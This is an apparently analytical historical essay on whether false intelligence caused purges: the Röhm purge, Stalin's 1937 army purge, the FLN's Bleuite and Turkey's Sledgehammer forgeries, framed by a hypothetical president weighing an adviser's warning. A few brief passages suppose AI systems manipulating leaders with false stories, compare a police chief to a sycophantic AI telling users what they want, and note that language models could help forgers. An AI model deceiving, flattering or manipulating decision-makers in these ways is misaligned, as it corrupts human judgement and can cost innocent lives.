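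The game also assumes that a purge takes time to weaken the officers. That is reasonable for dismissals, since Musharraf's supporters kept obeying him after Sharif dismissed him. But the president's adviser wants forty-one people jailed by Tuesday morning, which could stop a coup at once if it works. Sudduth excludes large-scale killing, arguing that only a ruler who has already consolidated power can organise it. The results therefore shouldn't be applied to Stalin in 1937, or to elected leaders, who aren't in the data.

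If rulers purge when their rivals look weak, as they do in the game, a false report that the general has lost his friends could be as dangerous to him as a false report that he is about to strike. The president should check a report of weakness just as carefully, though she may be more likely to forget because it doesn't frighten her.

### What the president does on Tuesday

Suppose the president has the general arrested on Monday night, and on Tuesday morning a colonel brings her proof that the two battalions were on an exercise. If the adviser deceived her, she should be appalled, release the general and investigate the adviser. If she wanted a pretext for the arrest, she will find another charge or arrest the colonel. If leaders are as hard to deceive as Singer thinks, this should rarely happen, because she would have questioned the colonel before ordering the arrest.

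The arrest list also helps distinguish a deceived leader from one who wanted a purge. A deceived leader gets the names from the warning, and some of them will probably surprise her. A leader who wanted a purge probably had most of the names already and may have chosen replacements before the warning arrived. She will also probably act when her rivals are weak, even if the evidence is still thin, whereas a deceived leader acts soon after the warning, even if the timing is terrible for her.

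The view that leaders resist deception is harder to test from history because it mostly concerns purges that didn't happen. A president who checks a false warning and dismisses it leaves little for historians to find, so a collection of famous purges will make leaders look more gullible than they are. Correcting for this would require counting the false warnings that leaders ignored, and intelligence services have little reason to publish them.

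The three views also differ about what better AI would change. If leaders can be fooled, more persuasive AI should lead to purges that they later regret. If the leader is the danger, a perfectly honest AI that obeys her could make things worse, because it would do the work of people who might have refused. And if leaders are hard to fool, more persuasive AI should make little difference as long as they still hear from people who don't depend on it. A real leader may fit more than one of these descriptions. One who dislikes the general and wants a reason to arrest him will probably believe the adviser sooner and check less.

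### Where the views part

The historical disagreement is over whether false reports caused past purges or only accompanied them. Someone who thinks leaders can be deceived has to find a case in which the leader believed the report and would not have acted without it. Forged evidence alone doesn't show this, because the leader may have ordered the forgery. Hitler's and Stalin's purges are obvious cases to examine, as are those in which the forger and the person who carried out the purge were clearly on different sides.

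A careful leader who knows that a warning may be false might still think it too dangerous to ignore, so an adviser could steer her without convincing her. Singer would expect her judgement and her other advisers to protect her. Whether they would depends on what she stands to lose by acting on a false warning or ignoring a true one, and on whether she can easily check it.

Deadlines and machines may weaken the judgement that is supposed to make leaders hard to deceive. Singer himself says that leaders under time pressure tend to settle on the first ideas they hear. In the Cuban missile crisis, American officials proposed many of their most dangerous options in the first days and later dropped them. He worries about weapons that could cut the time for deciding on a nuclear response from 15–30 minutes to less than ten. Experiments can test whether short deadlines make people decide worse and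 whether people believe a machine when they have good reason not to, though neither effect matters much if a leader has already made up her mind.

A leader who wants a purge needs only an AI system that will write what she asks for. To lead an unwilling president into one, an AI would have to keep up a false story while other people question it, and do so without anyone telling it to.

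## Germany in 1934 and the Soviet army in 1937: did false reports cause the purges?

In June 1934 Hitler had the leaders of his own paramilitary force shot for plotting a coup. Three years later Stalin had the commanders of his army shot on the same charge. Neither group was plotting a coup, but both dictators had received reports of a plot before they acted. Neither purge was a clear success for whoever produced the reports, because Hitler probably didn't believe his, and Stalin, who probably did, had helped to create the demand for them.

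### Röhm and the SA

The SA, or Storm Troopers, had carried out much of the intimidation and violence that accompanied the Nazi Party's rise. By June 1934 it had nearly three million men, while the Treaty of Versailles limited the regular army to 100,000. The SA's chief of staff, Ernst Röhm, was an old friend of Hitler's. He and his commanders thought the Nazi revolution was unfinished, and they wanted to drive out the conservative elites and replace the professional army with a "People's Army". Hitler needed those elites, especially the generals, for the war of expansion he was preparing.

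According to the United States Holocaust Memorial Museum's *Röhm Purge*, the intrigue against Röhm began as early as April 1934. Heinrich Himmler and Reinhard Heydrich, who led the SS, started working with Hermann Göring, the prime minister of Prussia, to persuade Hitler to eliminate him. In the middle of the year they planted rumours and evidence that Röhm was planning to overthrow the regime. Röhm was formally Himmler's superior at the time, because the SS was still part of the SA.

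The army's leaders also demanded that Hitler eliminate the SA if his government was to stay in power. President Paul von Hindenburg and the vice-chancellor, Franz von Papen, warned him about the regime's radicals as well. The army leaders threatened to overthrow Hitler and impose martial law if he didn't bring the radicals under control. So there was a real threat of a coup that spring, but it came from the generals who wanted to eliminate Röhm's SA.

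Hitler put off the decision for some time. On 17 June Papen gave a speech at the University of Marburg attacking the Nazis' failure to maintain the rule of law, and nationalist opposition seemed to be gathering around him. Hitler made up his mind in the last week of June, and on the 28th he ordered Röhm to assemble the top SA commanders at Bad Wiessee, a Bavarian spa. SS men surprised them there on the morning of 30 June, took them to Stadelheim prison in Munich and shot most of them. Hitler hesitated over Röhm himself until 1 July, when Theodor Eicke, the commandant of the Dachau concentration camp, shot Röhm in his cell on Hitler's order.

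Meanwhile the SS was killing people outside the SA. Its men murdered General Kurt von Schleicher, Hitler's predecessor as chancellor, and his wife. They also murdered two of Papen's aides and Gustav von Kahr, a Bavarian politician who had refused to support Hitler's failed putsch in 1923. Papen himself barely escaped. By 2 July about 100 people were dead, and the police had taken more than 1,100 into custody. Scholars have identified 90 of the dead by name.

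The army had lost its rival. Hitler made the SS independent of the SA on 20 July, which gave Himmler an organisation of his own, and within three years Himmler controlled all the German police. Göring was rid of a man he had stopped trusting. Hitler gained most. On 3 July his cabinet retroactively legalised the murders by law. When Hindenburg died on 2 August, Hitler merged the presidency with the chancellorship with the army's approval. The army's leaders wrote and swore a new oath to him personally.

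### How far Hitler believed it

The United States Holocaust Memorial Museum firmly states that Hitler knew Röhm had no plan to seize power, and attributes the purge mainly to his wish to keep the professional army. This is a judgement about Hitler's private thoughts, but his conduct fits it. He waited for weeks, then invited Röhm's commanders to a spa and expected them to come unprepared. A leader who believed that three million men were about to rise against him wouldn't usually do that. The planted evidence was also only about Röhm, so it can't explain why the SS killed a man who had let Hitler down in 1923.

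The false reports may still have been useful, because they let the propaganda minister, Joseph Goebbels, tell Germans that the dead were traitors who had planned to overthrow the government. They may also have helped Hitler to kill a friend, since people can half believe a story that makes a hard decision easier. But the army's ultimatum would have existed without the reports, and rumours alone seem unlikely to have persuaded Hitler to destroy the leadership of the force that had helped bring him to power.

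Hitler, then, mostly used the plot as a pretext, though he hadn't invented it. Himmler and Heydrich supplied it because they had their own reasons for wanting the purge.

### The story of the forged dossier

The Soviet case is better known as a story of deception. On 11 June 1937 a closed military court convicted eight senior officers of a "military-fascist plot" to overthrow the government with Nazi help, and all eight had been executed by the next day. The most famous was Marshal Mikhail Tukhachevsky, a hero of the Russian Civil War and the Red Army's main strategist.

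In the popular account, Heydrich's intelligence service forged a dossier that showed Tukhachevsky conspiring with the Germans. Nikolai Skoblin, a Russian exile who was secretly a Soviet agent, supposedly gave Heydrich the idea. The false information reached President Edvard Beneš of Czechoslovakia, who passed it on in good faith to the Soviet ambassador in Prague. Stalin read it and purged his officer corps, four years before Germany invaded. Heydrich really had helped plant evidence against Röhm, which may be one reason the story is easy to believe.

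There is no good evidence that a German service used fabricated intelligence to make Stalin purge his army in 1937. If the story were true, it would be close to a perfect example of a foreign service manipulating a leader into purging his own side. The historian Whitewood (2012), in *The Red Army and the Terror*, shows that versions of the story contradict one another. In one common version, Stalin ordered the forgery himself to have a credible excuse, and in another the Germans fooled him. Some versions have no physical dossier, only false information passed on by word of mouth.

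The versions rest largely on memoirs that historians have long distrusted, some by defectors from the Soviet political police and one by Walter Schellenberg, a German intelligence officer. Beneš wrote that he had learned of the plot second-hand, after one of Hitler's officials let slip that Hitler was secretly negotiating with Tukhachevsky. Later research has shown that his account is false too. The story might have faded if the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev hadn't endorsed it in the early 1960s. The story suited him because if German intrigue had influenced a suspicious Stalin, the Soviet system wasn't to blame.

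Whitewood has two further arguments. The Russian archives began to open in the early 1990s, but by 2012 nobody had found the dossier there, or any document that supported the story. Stalin also seems never to have used it. He and his senior officers discussed the arrests of their colleagues for four days at the start of June 1937, and nobody mentions a dossier in the surviving transcript. The prosecution did not use one at the trial either.

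The missing file is the weaker argument, since much of Stalin's personal archive and many police documents were still closed when Whitewood wrote. The silence at the meeting is harder to explain. Stalin might have been protecting a source, but he had to convince a room full of officers, some of whom were apparently shocked. His defence minister, Kliment Voroshilov, read them extracts from confessions. If Stalin had also held documents from Berlin, he would have had good reason to mention them then.

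Stalin didn't need a German dossier to suspect Tukhachevsky. The Soviet police had been collecting accusations against him for well over a decade, and had fabricated some of them themselves.

### The rumours that Soviet agents spread

In November 1921 the Soviet political police invented an underground movement called the Monarchist Union of Central Russia, whose supposed leaders worked for the police. The operation, known as the Trust, ran until 1927. Its main targets were the Whites, the anti-Bolshevik exiles who had lost the Civil War. The police wanted to learn the exiles' plans and stop them from carrying them out.

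Soviet agents needed impressive members for their fake conspiracy. The exiles already liked to imagine Tukhachevsky as a Russian Bonaparte, so the agents told them that he and other senior commanders secretly belonged to it. They supported the claim with fabricated documents that carried real signatures from the military leadership. Alexander Kutepov, a White general who was running a terrorist campaign against the Soviet Union, believed the story and held back. Polish and Estonian intelligence asked the fake movement for information about Red Army officers. By the operation's last year, its head, Artur Artuzov, was confident that almost everything Poland, France, Germany, Estonia and Japan believed about the Red Army was disinformation.

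Whitewood thinks the police knew in the 1920s that the rumours about Tukhachevsky were false. But the rumours outlived the operation, and in 1928 the Polish and English press was still reporting a supposed insurrection under his leadership. The police added such rumours to their files on him. An officer who opened his file ten years later would have found warnings from several countries, but the sources were correlated, and some of the warnings may have originated in the officer's own department.

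Whitewood (2011), in *Towards a New History of the Purge of the Military, 1937-1938*, describes how Genrikh Yagoda, who headed the political police in the mid-1930s, received material from Germany in 1932–33 that incriminated Tukhachevsky and other commanders. Yagoda realised that it came from a double agent and dismissed it. When the same source supplied more in 1937, his successor, Nikolai Yezhov, insisted it proved that there was a Trotskyist group in the army. This account comes from testimony that a former police officer gave in 1939, when Soviet testimony was not very reliable, so it may not be fully accurate.

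In January 1937 Artuzov, who had run the Trust, wrote to Yezhov about alleged sabotage by Tukhachevsky that foreign agents had reported to him. A few months later the police arrested Artuzov as well.

### The warning Stalin checked in 1930

Seven years before the army purge, Stalin had faced a situation very like the president's on Monday evening. In August 1930, during a police operation against former tsarist officers, two men who worked at a military academy told their interrogators that Tukhachevsky led a conspiracy to seize power. One of them later said that the police had forced him to say it.

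On 10 September the head of the political police, Vyacheslav Menzhinsky, sent Stalin the testimony and offered him a choice between arresting the most active conspirators immediately and watching the group until Stalin returned to Moscow. Menzhinsky warned that waiting was risky because the group was "maturing very quickly". The group didn't exist, so the urgency was manufactured, whether or not Menzhinsky knew it.

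Stalin waited anyway. After two weeks he wrote to his ally Sergo Ordzhonikidze that the accusation might be true but needed careful thought, and suggested leaving it until mid-October. Then the two of them and Voroshilov brought Tukhachevsky face to face with his accusers and questioned three officers about him. Nobody had attempted a coup in the six weeks since the warning, and on 23 October Stalin told Vyacheslav Molotov, another close ally, that Tukhachevsky had turned out to be "100% clean".

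Stalin was extremely suspicious, and the head of his police had told him that delay was dangerous, but he still took the time to hear the accused. This is some of the best evidence for the view that leaders are hard to deceive about their own survival.

He was sceptical only about Tukhachevsky, though, and accepted the rest of the case. The police went on to arrest large numbers of former tsarist officers. A few police officials doubted that the local cases were parts of one national plot, and the Politburo, the Communist Party's top committee, removed them from their posts.

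### How Stalin and the police convinced each other

When Yezhov took over the political police in September 1936, he was already convinced that Stalin's old opponents were working with foreign powers. Germany and Japan signed a pact against international communism that November. Rumours about the army also kept arriving from abroad. In January 1937 the Berlin correspondent of the party newspaper *Pravda* reported talk of a secret link between Soviet commanders and the Nazis, and named Tukhachevsky. In March the French war minister apparently told the Soviet ambassador that Germans were planning a coup in Moscow with the help of Red Army officers. Whitewood (2015), in *The Purge of the Red Army and the Soviet Mass Operations, 1937–38*, thinks the German government may have spread some of these rumours deliberately. Fabricated intelligence could therefore have contributed to the purge even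 if nobody forged a dossier.

At a party meeting in February and March, Voroshilov said that the army contained few enemies. Molotov answered that if there were saboteurs throughout the economy, it would be ridiculous to think the military had none. He would hardly have said this without Stalin's approval, and the generals understood what was expected of them. Within weeks Voroshilov was blaming fires on Japanese agents, and the army's chief political officer, Yan Gamarnik, was telling colleagues that spies had penetrated its staffs and academies. On 10 May Voroshilov sent Stalin a long report on how to deal with infiltration, which he had played down that winter. Stalin may have read it as independent confirmation, although Voroshilov had changed his account under pressure from Stalin's own circle.

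Yezhov supplied the confessions. He was purging Yagoda's allies from the political police, and in late April three of them became the first to accuse Tukhachevsky directly. Their agency had spent years inventing conspiracies, so they knew how to describe one. A brigade commander repeated the accusation in early May. On 10 May Stalin and his colleagues demoted Tukhachevsky to a command on the Volga. The police arrested him on 22 May, and the transcript of his confession has blood on it. Under interrogation, two other officers, Boris Feldman and Vitaly Primakov, each named about forty more people.

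By the end of May a great many people appeared to agree that there was a plot. But interrogators who beat prisoners until they confess will get confessions from the innocent as well as the guilty. The value of a confession depends on how much more likely it is if there is a plot than if there isn't:

odds of a plot after a confession = odds before × *P*(confession | plot) ÷ *P*(confession | no plot)

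If torture makes the two probabilities equal, the fraction is 1, and neither one such confession nor forty should change the odds. Stalin seems to have counted each confession as further evidence.

Stalin did try to check the accusations. He held off arresting most of the accused for more than a week, and on 13 May he saw Tukhachevsky in the Kremlin, though no record of their conversation survives. Between 21 and 28 May he met Yezhov regularly. In 1930, however, he had heard from the accused and from officers who had not been accused. By late May 1937, further checking mostly meant reading more confessions supplied by Yezhov.

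The people from the 1930 inquiry were also dying or being arrested. Ordzhonikidze had killed himself in February. Of the three officers whom Stalin had questioned about Tukhachevsky, Iona Yakir was now among the accused, Gamarnik killed himself on 31 May, and the police arrested Ivan Dubovoi in August.

Yezhov may have believed in the plot himself, and he could reinforce Stalin's fears without lying to him. He knew from Stalin's speeches what Stalin feared, much as an over-agreeable AI system can infer from a user's questions what answer the user wants. When Yezhov then found spies, Stalin could conclude that he had been right to worry, which gave Yezhov a reason to look for more. Slowing this down was risky. The party had just condemned the previous police leadership for failing to expose enemies quickly enough, and Feldman, who had objected to dismissing officers indiscriminately, was one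 of the first commanders the police arrested.

### The toll

At the June meeting Stalin asked the army for more denunciations and said that "5% of truth" in a report would be enough, in effect inviting accusations that were almost entirely false. In the nine days after the trial, the police arrested 980 senior officers. By August the army's political directorate had received more than ten thousand letters.

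The purge ran until November 1938. About 35,000 army leaders lost their posts, the police arrested nearly 10,000, and thousands were executed. The army later reinstated more than 11,000 people, so it came to regard about a third of the dismissals as mistakes. It could have discovered this much earlier, because in March 1938 the head of its personnel section reviewed complaints and found that in the overwhelming majority of cases nobody had checked the incriminating material.

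Whitewood argues that finding "spies" among trusted army officers frightened Stalin into acting against groups that he trusted far less. At the end of July 1937 the police began mass operations against ordinary people, including former kulaks (peasants whom the state had labelled as rich) and later national minorities. They sentenced about 1.15 million people and executed 683,000. The timing fits this argument, but Whitewood admits that any explanation is partly speculation while important documents remain secret. Other historians put more weight on the approaching war, or on local party bosses who feared losing an election.

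### The older view: a bid for more power

For decades many Western historians thought Stalin knew that the officers were innocent. John Erickson, Robert Conquest and Adam Ulam treated the army purge as part of his drive for total power, in which he removed commanders who might have opposed him. Some Russian historians still make a similar argument. If they are right, Stalin used the alleged plot as a pretext, as Hitler had done in 1934.

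Whitewood mainly objects that the timing makes little sense. Stalin expected a world war and was spending heavily to prepare the army for it, so this was a terrible time to remove its best commanders. He had also promoted these men himself. If he had long planned to kill them, it is odd that he moved Yakir to Leningrad, still an important command. A list of planned attendees for the June meeting, drawn up around 21 May, included Tukhachevsky and Yakir. At the meeting, Stalin called Yakir one of the best commanders.

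Some of this evidence is weaker than it looks. A careful dictator would also move a general away from troops who know him before arresting him. Stalin could easily have faked surprise in front of his officers. In November 1937 he told Georgi Dimitrov, the head of the Communist International, that he had known about the conspiracy the year before and had waited to catch more of those involved. Whitewood interprets this claim as an attempt to look far-sighted, which is plausible but hard to prove.

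Stalin's behaviour in 1930 is better evidence that he wasn't simply looking for an excuse. He had recently called Tukhachevsky's plans for expanding the army worse than counter-revolution, but when the police gave him a reason to get rid of Tukhachevsky, he turned it down. He could have changed by 1937. He could also have wanted more power and believed in the plot, since a dictator who fears a coup has both reasons to remove his generals.

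There is no convincing evidence that the plot was real. Several newspapers and foreign observers believed it was at the time, and some Russian authors still do, but the Soviet Supreme Court cleared the main defendants in 1957. The police had some true facts to build on. Nearly all the senior commanders had studied in Germany while the two armies were cooperating, and Primakov was a former supporter of Trotsky. In 1936 Tukhachevsky had accused Voroshilov and another commander of hoarding power in the army. Someone already looking for treason could find it in facts like these, so the case was largely one of misread intelligence, with forced confessions filling the gaps in the evidence.

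### Pretext in Berlin, misreading in Moscow

The two purges differ fairly clearly in how the victims were chosen. In 1934 the SS killed people whose offences against Hitler were years old and had nothing to do with Röhm's supposed coup. Stalin's list grew out of the interrogations, and some of the names seem to have surprised him. Hitler also acted when the purge would win him the army's support, much as research on dictators would predict, while Stalin weakened his army just when he expected to need it.

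Neither Hitler nor Stalin was clearly tricked into a purge he didn't want. Himmler and Heydrich produced false evidence and got their purge, but the army was already demanding it. False reports probably mattered more in Moscow. Whitewood thinks Stalin might never have approved the arrests of the senior commanders without the wider spy scare. Yet Stalin had encouraged the scare himself and relied on a police chief who was removing the officials most likely to recognise an old rumour.

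By May 1937 anyone who wanted Tukhachevsky dead would hardly have needed to forge anything, because one more accusation would have fitted what Stalin was hearing from every side. Menzhinsky had brought Stalin much the same accusation in 1930 and warned him not to wait, but Stalin looked into it and let Tukhachevsky go.

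## Algeria in 1958 and Turkey in 2010: purges built on forged evidence

Heydrich's dossier on Tukhachevsky was probably a myth, but French officers in Algeria did something similar about twenty years later. They convinced an enemy commander, Amirouche Aït Hamouda, that his ranks were full of traitors, and he had large numbers of loyal fighters killed. Amirouche was at war with the French, so nobody can suspect him of ordering the forgery himself, as Stalin does in one version of the dossier story. In Turkey, hundreds of officers were imprisoned in 2012 on the basis of forged computer files, and the people who gained were much closer to the government than the French were to Amirouche.

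### The Bleuite

The National Liberation Front, or FLN, had been fighting France for Algerian independence since November 1954. Amirouche led its forces in Kabylia, a mountainous region east of Algiers that the movement called Wilaya III. In Algiers, a French captain named Paul-Alain Léger ran a network of captured militants who had changed sides. Their blue workers' overalls gave the purge its name, the *Bleuite*, roughly "the blue sickness".

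The French wanted Amirouche to think that they had agents throughout Kabylia. According to the publisher's summary of *Opération Bleuite, infiltration et d'intoxication pendant la Guerre d'Algérie* on BookBeat, French intelligence drew up lists of Algerians supposedly working for the French army and, from 1957, got the lists to FLN commanders. In the best-known episode, for which Léger himself is the main source, he let a young woman from the movement see papers that incriminated FLN officers in Kabylia, and then released her. She took the story back to the guerrillas, who suspected her too and tortured her until she gave them names.

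The papers the French planted only had to start the purge. The French didn't have to forge evidence against most of the people who died, because prisoners named others under torture. Suppose every prisoner names three new people and the interrogators arrest all three. One prisoner leads to three, then nine, then 27, and after six rounds the total is 1,093. If the commander instead checks each name before making an arrest, and clears two of every three, each prisoner leads to only one more and the total after six rounds is seven.

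The comics author Jacques Ferrandez says in an interview with Casemate (2021) that the victims were mostly intellectuals, students and secondary-school pupils. Amirouche had worked hard to recruit such people. A sympathetic biography by Saïd Sadi, on the website of Hoggar (2011), describes how Amirouche took in many of the pupils who joined the guerrillas during a school strike in May 1956. The victims were probably easy to suspect because they had been to French schools and often came from towns the French army controlled.

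Sadi also gives some reason to think that Amirouche wasn't looking for an excuse to kill people. In 1955 Amirouche tolerated Algerians who worked for the colonial administration as long as they occasionally gave the guerrillas clothes, money or information, and he tried to limit summary punishments in his area. Sadi admires Amirouche, so his account may be too favorable, but it suggests that the planted evidence changed what Amirouche did.

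Amirouche also had good reason to fear French double agents, because the FLN had used double agents against the French. In 1956, in an operation called Oiseau bleu ("Blue Bird"), French intelligence armed several hundred Kabyles to fight the FLN, without realising that the FLN had supplied the men. *Quand l'oiseau bleu devint boomerang*, an article in the Algerian newspaper L'Expression, describes the operation as a bitter failure for colonial intelligence.

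The deception also depended on how the FLN already treated its members. *When the world's at stake*, a War on the Rocks review of the survivor Mauduit's memoir, concludes that French intelligence "sparked and stoked" the purge by playing on some leaders' paranoia and on the movement's habit of enforcing discipline through torture and executions. In *Algérie, 1954-1962. Le peuple et le FLN*, the historian Meynier (2026) traces independent Algeria's authoritarianism to the wartime FLN. Mauduit also described a local commander who was killing Kabyles and FLN members he saw as a threat, to strengthen his own control. This commander, who apparently wasn't Amirouche, a Kabyle himself, may have used the hunt for traitors as a pretext.

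Estimates of the death toll are rough because a purge in mountain camps leaves few records. French officers also had a reason to exaggerate the number, and Amirouche's comrades had a reason to play it down. The review of Mauduit's memoir puts the toll in the thousands, and the publisher's summary puts it at more than 4,500. That is possible, since a commonly repeated figure for all the FLN's internal purges during the war is 12,000.

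The purge disorganised the resistance, which lost many of its educated members. Amirouche warned commanders in other regions that the plot had reached their regions too, which helped spread the fear. French troops killed him in March 1959. The FLN still won the war in 1962, and Algerians now honour Amirouche as a national hero.

It is hard to say how much of this damage the French caused. The Wilson Center notes that histories of French covert action against the FLN rest largely on unreliable memoirs and oral history. French files are starting to become public, but the ones the centre has released are about assassinations and sabotage. An intelligence officer who describes destroying a guerrilla region with a few papers is describing the high point of his career, and may exaggerate. The killings are more certain because people on the Algerian side have described them too.

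### A coup plan in a suitcase

On 20 January 2010 the Turkish newspaper *Taraf* reported that army officers had planned a coup in 2003 against the newly elected government of Recep Tayyip Erdoğan's party, the AKP. The plan, code-named "Sledgehammer", involved bombing mosques, bringing down a Turkish jet and arresting politicians and journalists. An anonymous source had given the paper a suitcase full of documents, CDs and recordings. The alleged leader was Çetin Doğan, a retired general who had commanded the First Army in Istanbul.

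Doğan's daughter Pınar and her husband, the economist Dani Rodrik, were academics in the United States. The Chronicle of Higher Education's *An Economist Turns Sleuth* reports that the general told them he had never heard of Sledgehammer. They believed him, but thought someone might have added his name to a real plan, so they began to examine the documents. They were not neutral, but outsiders can check most of what they found.

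Rodrik (2014) recalls in *The Plot Against the Generals* that the first problems appeared within days. The supposed plotters of 2003 intended to work with an ultranationalist group that didn't exist until 2006. They also listed a drug company as Yeni Recordati, a name it took only after the Italian firm Recordati bought it in 2008. Pınar Doğan found dozens of such errors using only a search engine. On 6 April, less than eleven weeks after the leak, Rodrik and Dogan (2010) publicly challenged the case in *How Turkey Manufactured a Coup Plot*.

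The suitcase did contain genuine recordings of a military seminar that Doğan chaired in March 2003 about an imaginary crisis that included an Islamist uprising. Rodrik admits that parts of the seminar were improper for an army in a democracy. Some officers mentioned AKP politicians by name, and Doğan, his father-in-law, seems to have thought that such a crisis might really come. But 162 people attended the seminar, and prosecutors charged only 52 of them. The other 313 defendants were in the case only because their names appeared in the disputed files. The recordings did not mention Sledgehammer, but they made those files look more credible.

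### Calibri in 2003

A Word file records who last saved it and when, and the names and dates in the Sledgehammer files fit the alleged plot. But the date comes from the computer's clock, which anyone can set back. *A Turkish Tragedy*, in The National Interest, reports that experts from TÜBİTAK, Turkey's state research council, still authenticated the CDs from these records alone.

In February 2012 Doğan's lawyer hired Arsenal Consulting, an American digital forensics firm, to look for anything suspicious in the files on three of the CDs. Five weeks later, Arsenal Consulting's *Preliminary Report* (2012) showed that 67 documents on two of the CDs contained references to the typeface Calibri. The documents had supposedly last been saved in 2002 or 2003, but Microsoft first released Calibri to the public in mid-2006, with a trial version of Office 2007.

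Most of these references were invisible to an ordinary reader. Calibri was the default typeface in Office 2007, so the program could write its name into a file even if none of the text used it. *Did Microsoft steal its fonts from the Turkish army?* (Rodrik, 2012) uses the main coup plan as an example. The plan is in Arial and saved in Word 97 format, both common in 2003, but its raw data contains the word "Calibri". Someone must therefore have worked on it in Office 2007 before saving it in the older format.

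Arsenal Consulting found another nine files, all PowerPoint presentations, that contained 6,274 references to a technical standard from late 2006. The references included an internet domain first registered in October 2005. These files brought the number of documents with forged dates to 76. Both discs were also dated March 2003, but each had been written in a single session, so the newer files were not added later and the discs could not be older than mid-2006.

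Some people who believed the coup plan was real replied that the plotters must have updated it over the years. But *When no amount of evidence will shake the faith* (2012), a post on Rodrik and Doğan's blog Balyoz Davası ve Gerçekler, points out that the main plan's metadata gives 2 December 2002 as the date it was last saved. A genuine update would have a later date. The plotters would presumably also have replaced officers who had since retired, but the files name only people who were serving at the time.

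Arsenal Consulting worked for the defence, which is a reason to check its findings. Anyone with a copy of the discs can do so easily by searching them for the word "Calibri". German and Turkish specialists also found traces of Office 2007.

Before any of this came out, prosecutors had found what looked like strong confirmation that the plans came from the military. In late 2010 an anonymous tip led them to a naval base at Gölcük, where they found sacks of material under the floor of the intelligence unit. One CD was almost identical to the one given to *Taraf*, and a hard drive contained further coup documents. But the navy had last used the drive in July 2009, and somebody had copied the files onto it afterwards from a computer with its clock set back. The two discoveries were not independent, and the second showed only that the forgers could get into a naval base or knew someone who could.

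### Why the courts convicted anyway

At the end of March 2012 one of the defendants, an officer and software engineer named Abdurrahman Başbuğ, told the court that the files came from Office 2007. When the defence presented expert reports that confirmed this, the presiding judge said "OK" and moved on. That September the court convicted more than 300 of the 365 defendants and sentenced General Doğan to 20 years.

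The judges later said that opening a 2003 document in Office 2007 would make it look newer. Even if that were true, it couldn't have changed files on a disc finalized in 2003, and forensic examiners work on an exact copy rather than the original. In October 2013 the appeals court upheld 237 of the convictions and didn't mention the problem.

Rodrik thinks the judges knew what they were doing. The government had appointed the presiding judge two days before the trial began. The court repeatedly refused to appoint its own experts to look for tampering. It also refused to hear the former head of the land forces, which is hard to explain innocently because the indictment credited him with stopping the coup and he had said publicly that he had never heard of it.

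A fair-minded observer could still have believed in the plot at first. The Turkish army had overthrown several governments, and General Doğan had been prominent when it forced an Islamist-led coalition out of office in 1997. TÜBİTAK was a respected public body, while the contrary reports came from experts the defendants had hired. Many liberals were glad to see the army held to account. *Turkey's ugly tradition of forged documents*, a column in Hürriyet Daily News, recalls that anti-militarist democrats applauded the arrests, though the columnist was unsure about the wilder accusations and disliked the mood of revenge.

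One of *Taraf*'s editors later defended the paper by arguing that the plans were too detailed to be fake. But forgers can add as much detail as they like, and here it helped to expose them, because every company and organisation they named was another chance to get a date wrong. A forger with a language model could probably catch most of these errors before release, so investigators may not be able to rely on them in future.

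The forensic evidence was much the same in 2014 as in 2012, but the politics had changed. Erdoğan had been an ally of Fethullah Gülen, a Turkish cleric living in the United States whose followers held many posts in the police and courts. The two sides fell out, and prosecutors linked to Gülen opened a corruption investigation into Erdoğan's circle. Erdoğan's chief adviser then admitted that there had been a plot against the army. In June 2014 the Constitutional Court ruled unanimously that the trial had been unfair, and the 230 defendants still in prison went free. At the retrial, the prosecutor argued that the digital evidence was fake, and on 31 March 2015 the court acquitted all 236 defendants.

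### Who gained from the empty posts

The acquittals came too late to restore the old leadership. The chief of the general staff, Işık Koşaner, had resigned in July 2011 with the heads of the army, navy and air force. Koşaner said he could no longer protect the rights of his personnel. Erdoğan accepted the resignations and appointed a new chief, and the army stopped being a serious rival to his government.

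Each imprisoned officer also left a post for someone else to fill. Rodrik believes that Gülen's followers were behind the forgeries, and the Turkish Ministry of Foreign Affairs has since accused them of using forged documents and sham trials to purge their opponents, including those in the army, and of attempting a coup in July 2016. The ministry has an interest in blaming them, because Erdoğan had supported the prosecutions, and Gülen denied any part in the coup attempt. If the ministry is right, the purge over the invented coup plot removed some of the officers who might have resisted the 2016 attempt.

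Members of Erdoğan's party now describe themselves as victims of the deception. Rodrik rejects this because he personally showed a senior minister the evidence of forgery early in the case. When the story broke, Erdoğan said he had known about the coup preparations at the time. He may have believed in the plot, since he had real reasons to fear the army, but he was getting what he wanted and made little effort to find out whether it was real. He came much closer than Amirouche to using forged evidence as a pretext.

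### Who could have checked, and how long it would have taken

Checking the Turkish files was quick and cheap. Mark Spencer, who owns Arsenal Consulting, told the Chelsea Record that he had expected a small job, because his firm usually examines hundreds or thousands of times more data than the three CDs and one hard drive in this case held. The police, prosecutors or judges could have ordered the same examination at any time in the two and a half years before the verdict.

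They had no deadline either. The supposed coup plot was seven years old when *Taraf* published the plans, and its alleged leader had retired. The forgers succeeded without manufactured urgency because the people who could order a check had decided not to, or were content with the answer they already had.

Amirouche's position was harder. He couldn't send Léger's papers to a laboratory, and the French army was hunting him. But according to Sadi, he had built an unusually good network of messengers, and his local commanders had to send him regular reports on their operations and the enemy's movements. He could have searched these reports for signs of betrayal, such as French troops turning up at places that only a suspect knew about. That might have taken weeks or months, during which any real traitors could have done harm.

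He would also have had to stop the torture, or at least stop treating its results as confirmation. The people around him probably found that difficult to suggest, because a man who spoke up for a prisoner could easily become the next suspect. The FLN's leaders outside the region might have intervened, but they were far away. Mauduit had to escape across the Sahara on horseback to tell his superiors about the killings he knew of.

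### The forgeries that failed

The Bleuite and Sledgehammer are famous because they worked, but Rodrik also mentions two forgeries that failed. In one case, in 2005, a well-known person connected to the Gülen movement gave Eric Edelman, the American ambassador in Ankara, what he described as a coup plan leaked from the Turkish military. The embassy analysed the document and found that it was forged, and nobody lost his job over it. Edelman told Rodrik about the incident.

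The other failure was in March 2009, at an air base in Kayseri, Turkey. Investigators caught a non-commissioned officer planting forged documents on a military computer to discredit the base commander. He wrote a detailed confession and said that a member of the Gülen movement had given him the files. But a court then convicted Colonel Zeki Üçok, the military prosecutor who had uncovered the scheme, of extracting the confession by hypnosis. The conviction was based on a medical report written a year after the confession. The non-commissioned officer went back to work. A failed forgery can still leave a misleading record if the forger's allies control what happens afterward.

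Failures like these mostly go unrecorded, as do the false warnings that leaders check and dismiss, and the success rate depends on how many of both there were. If two forgeries led to purges, the success rate is one in two if two others failed, but one in a hundred if 198 others did.

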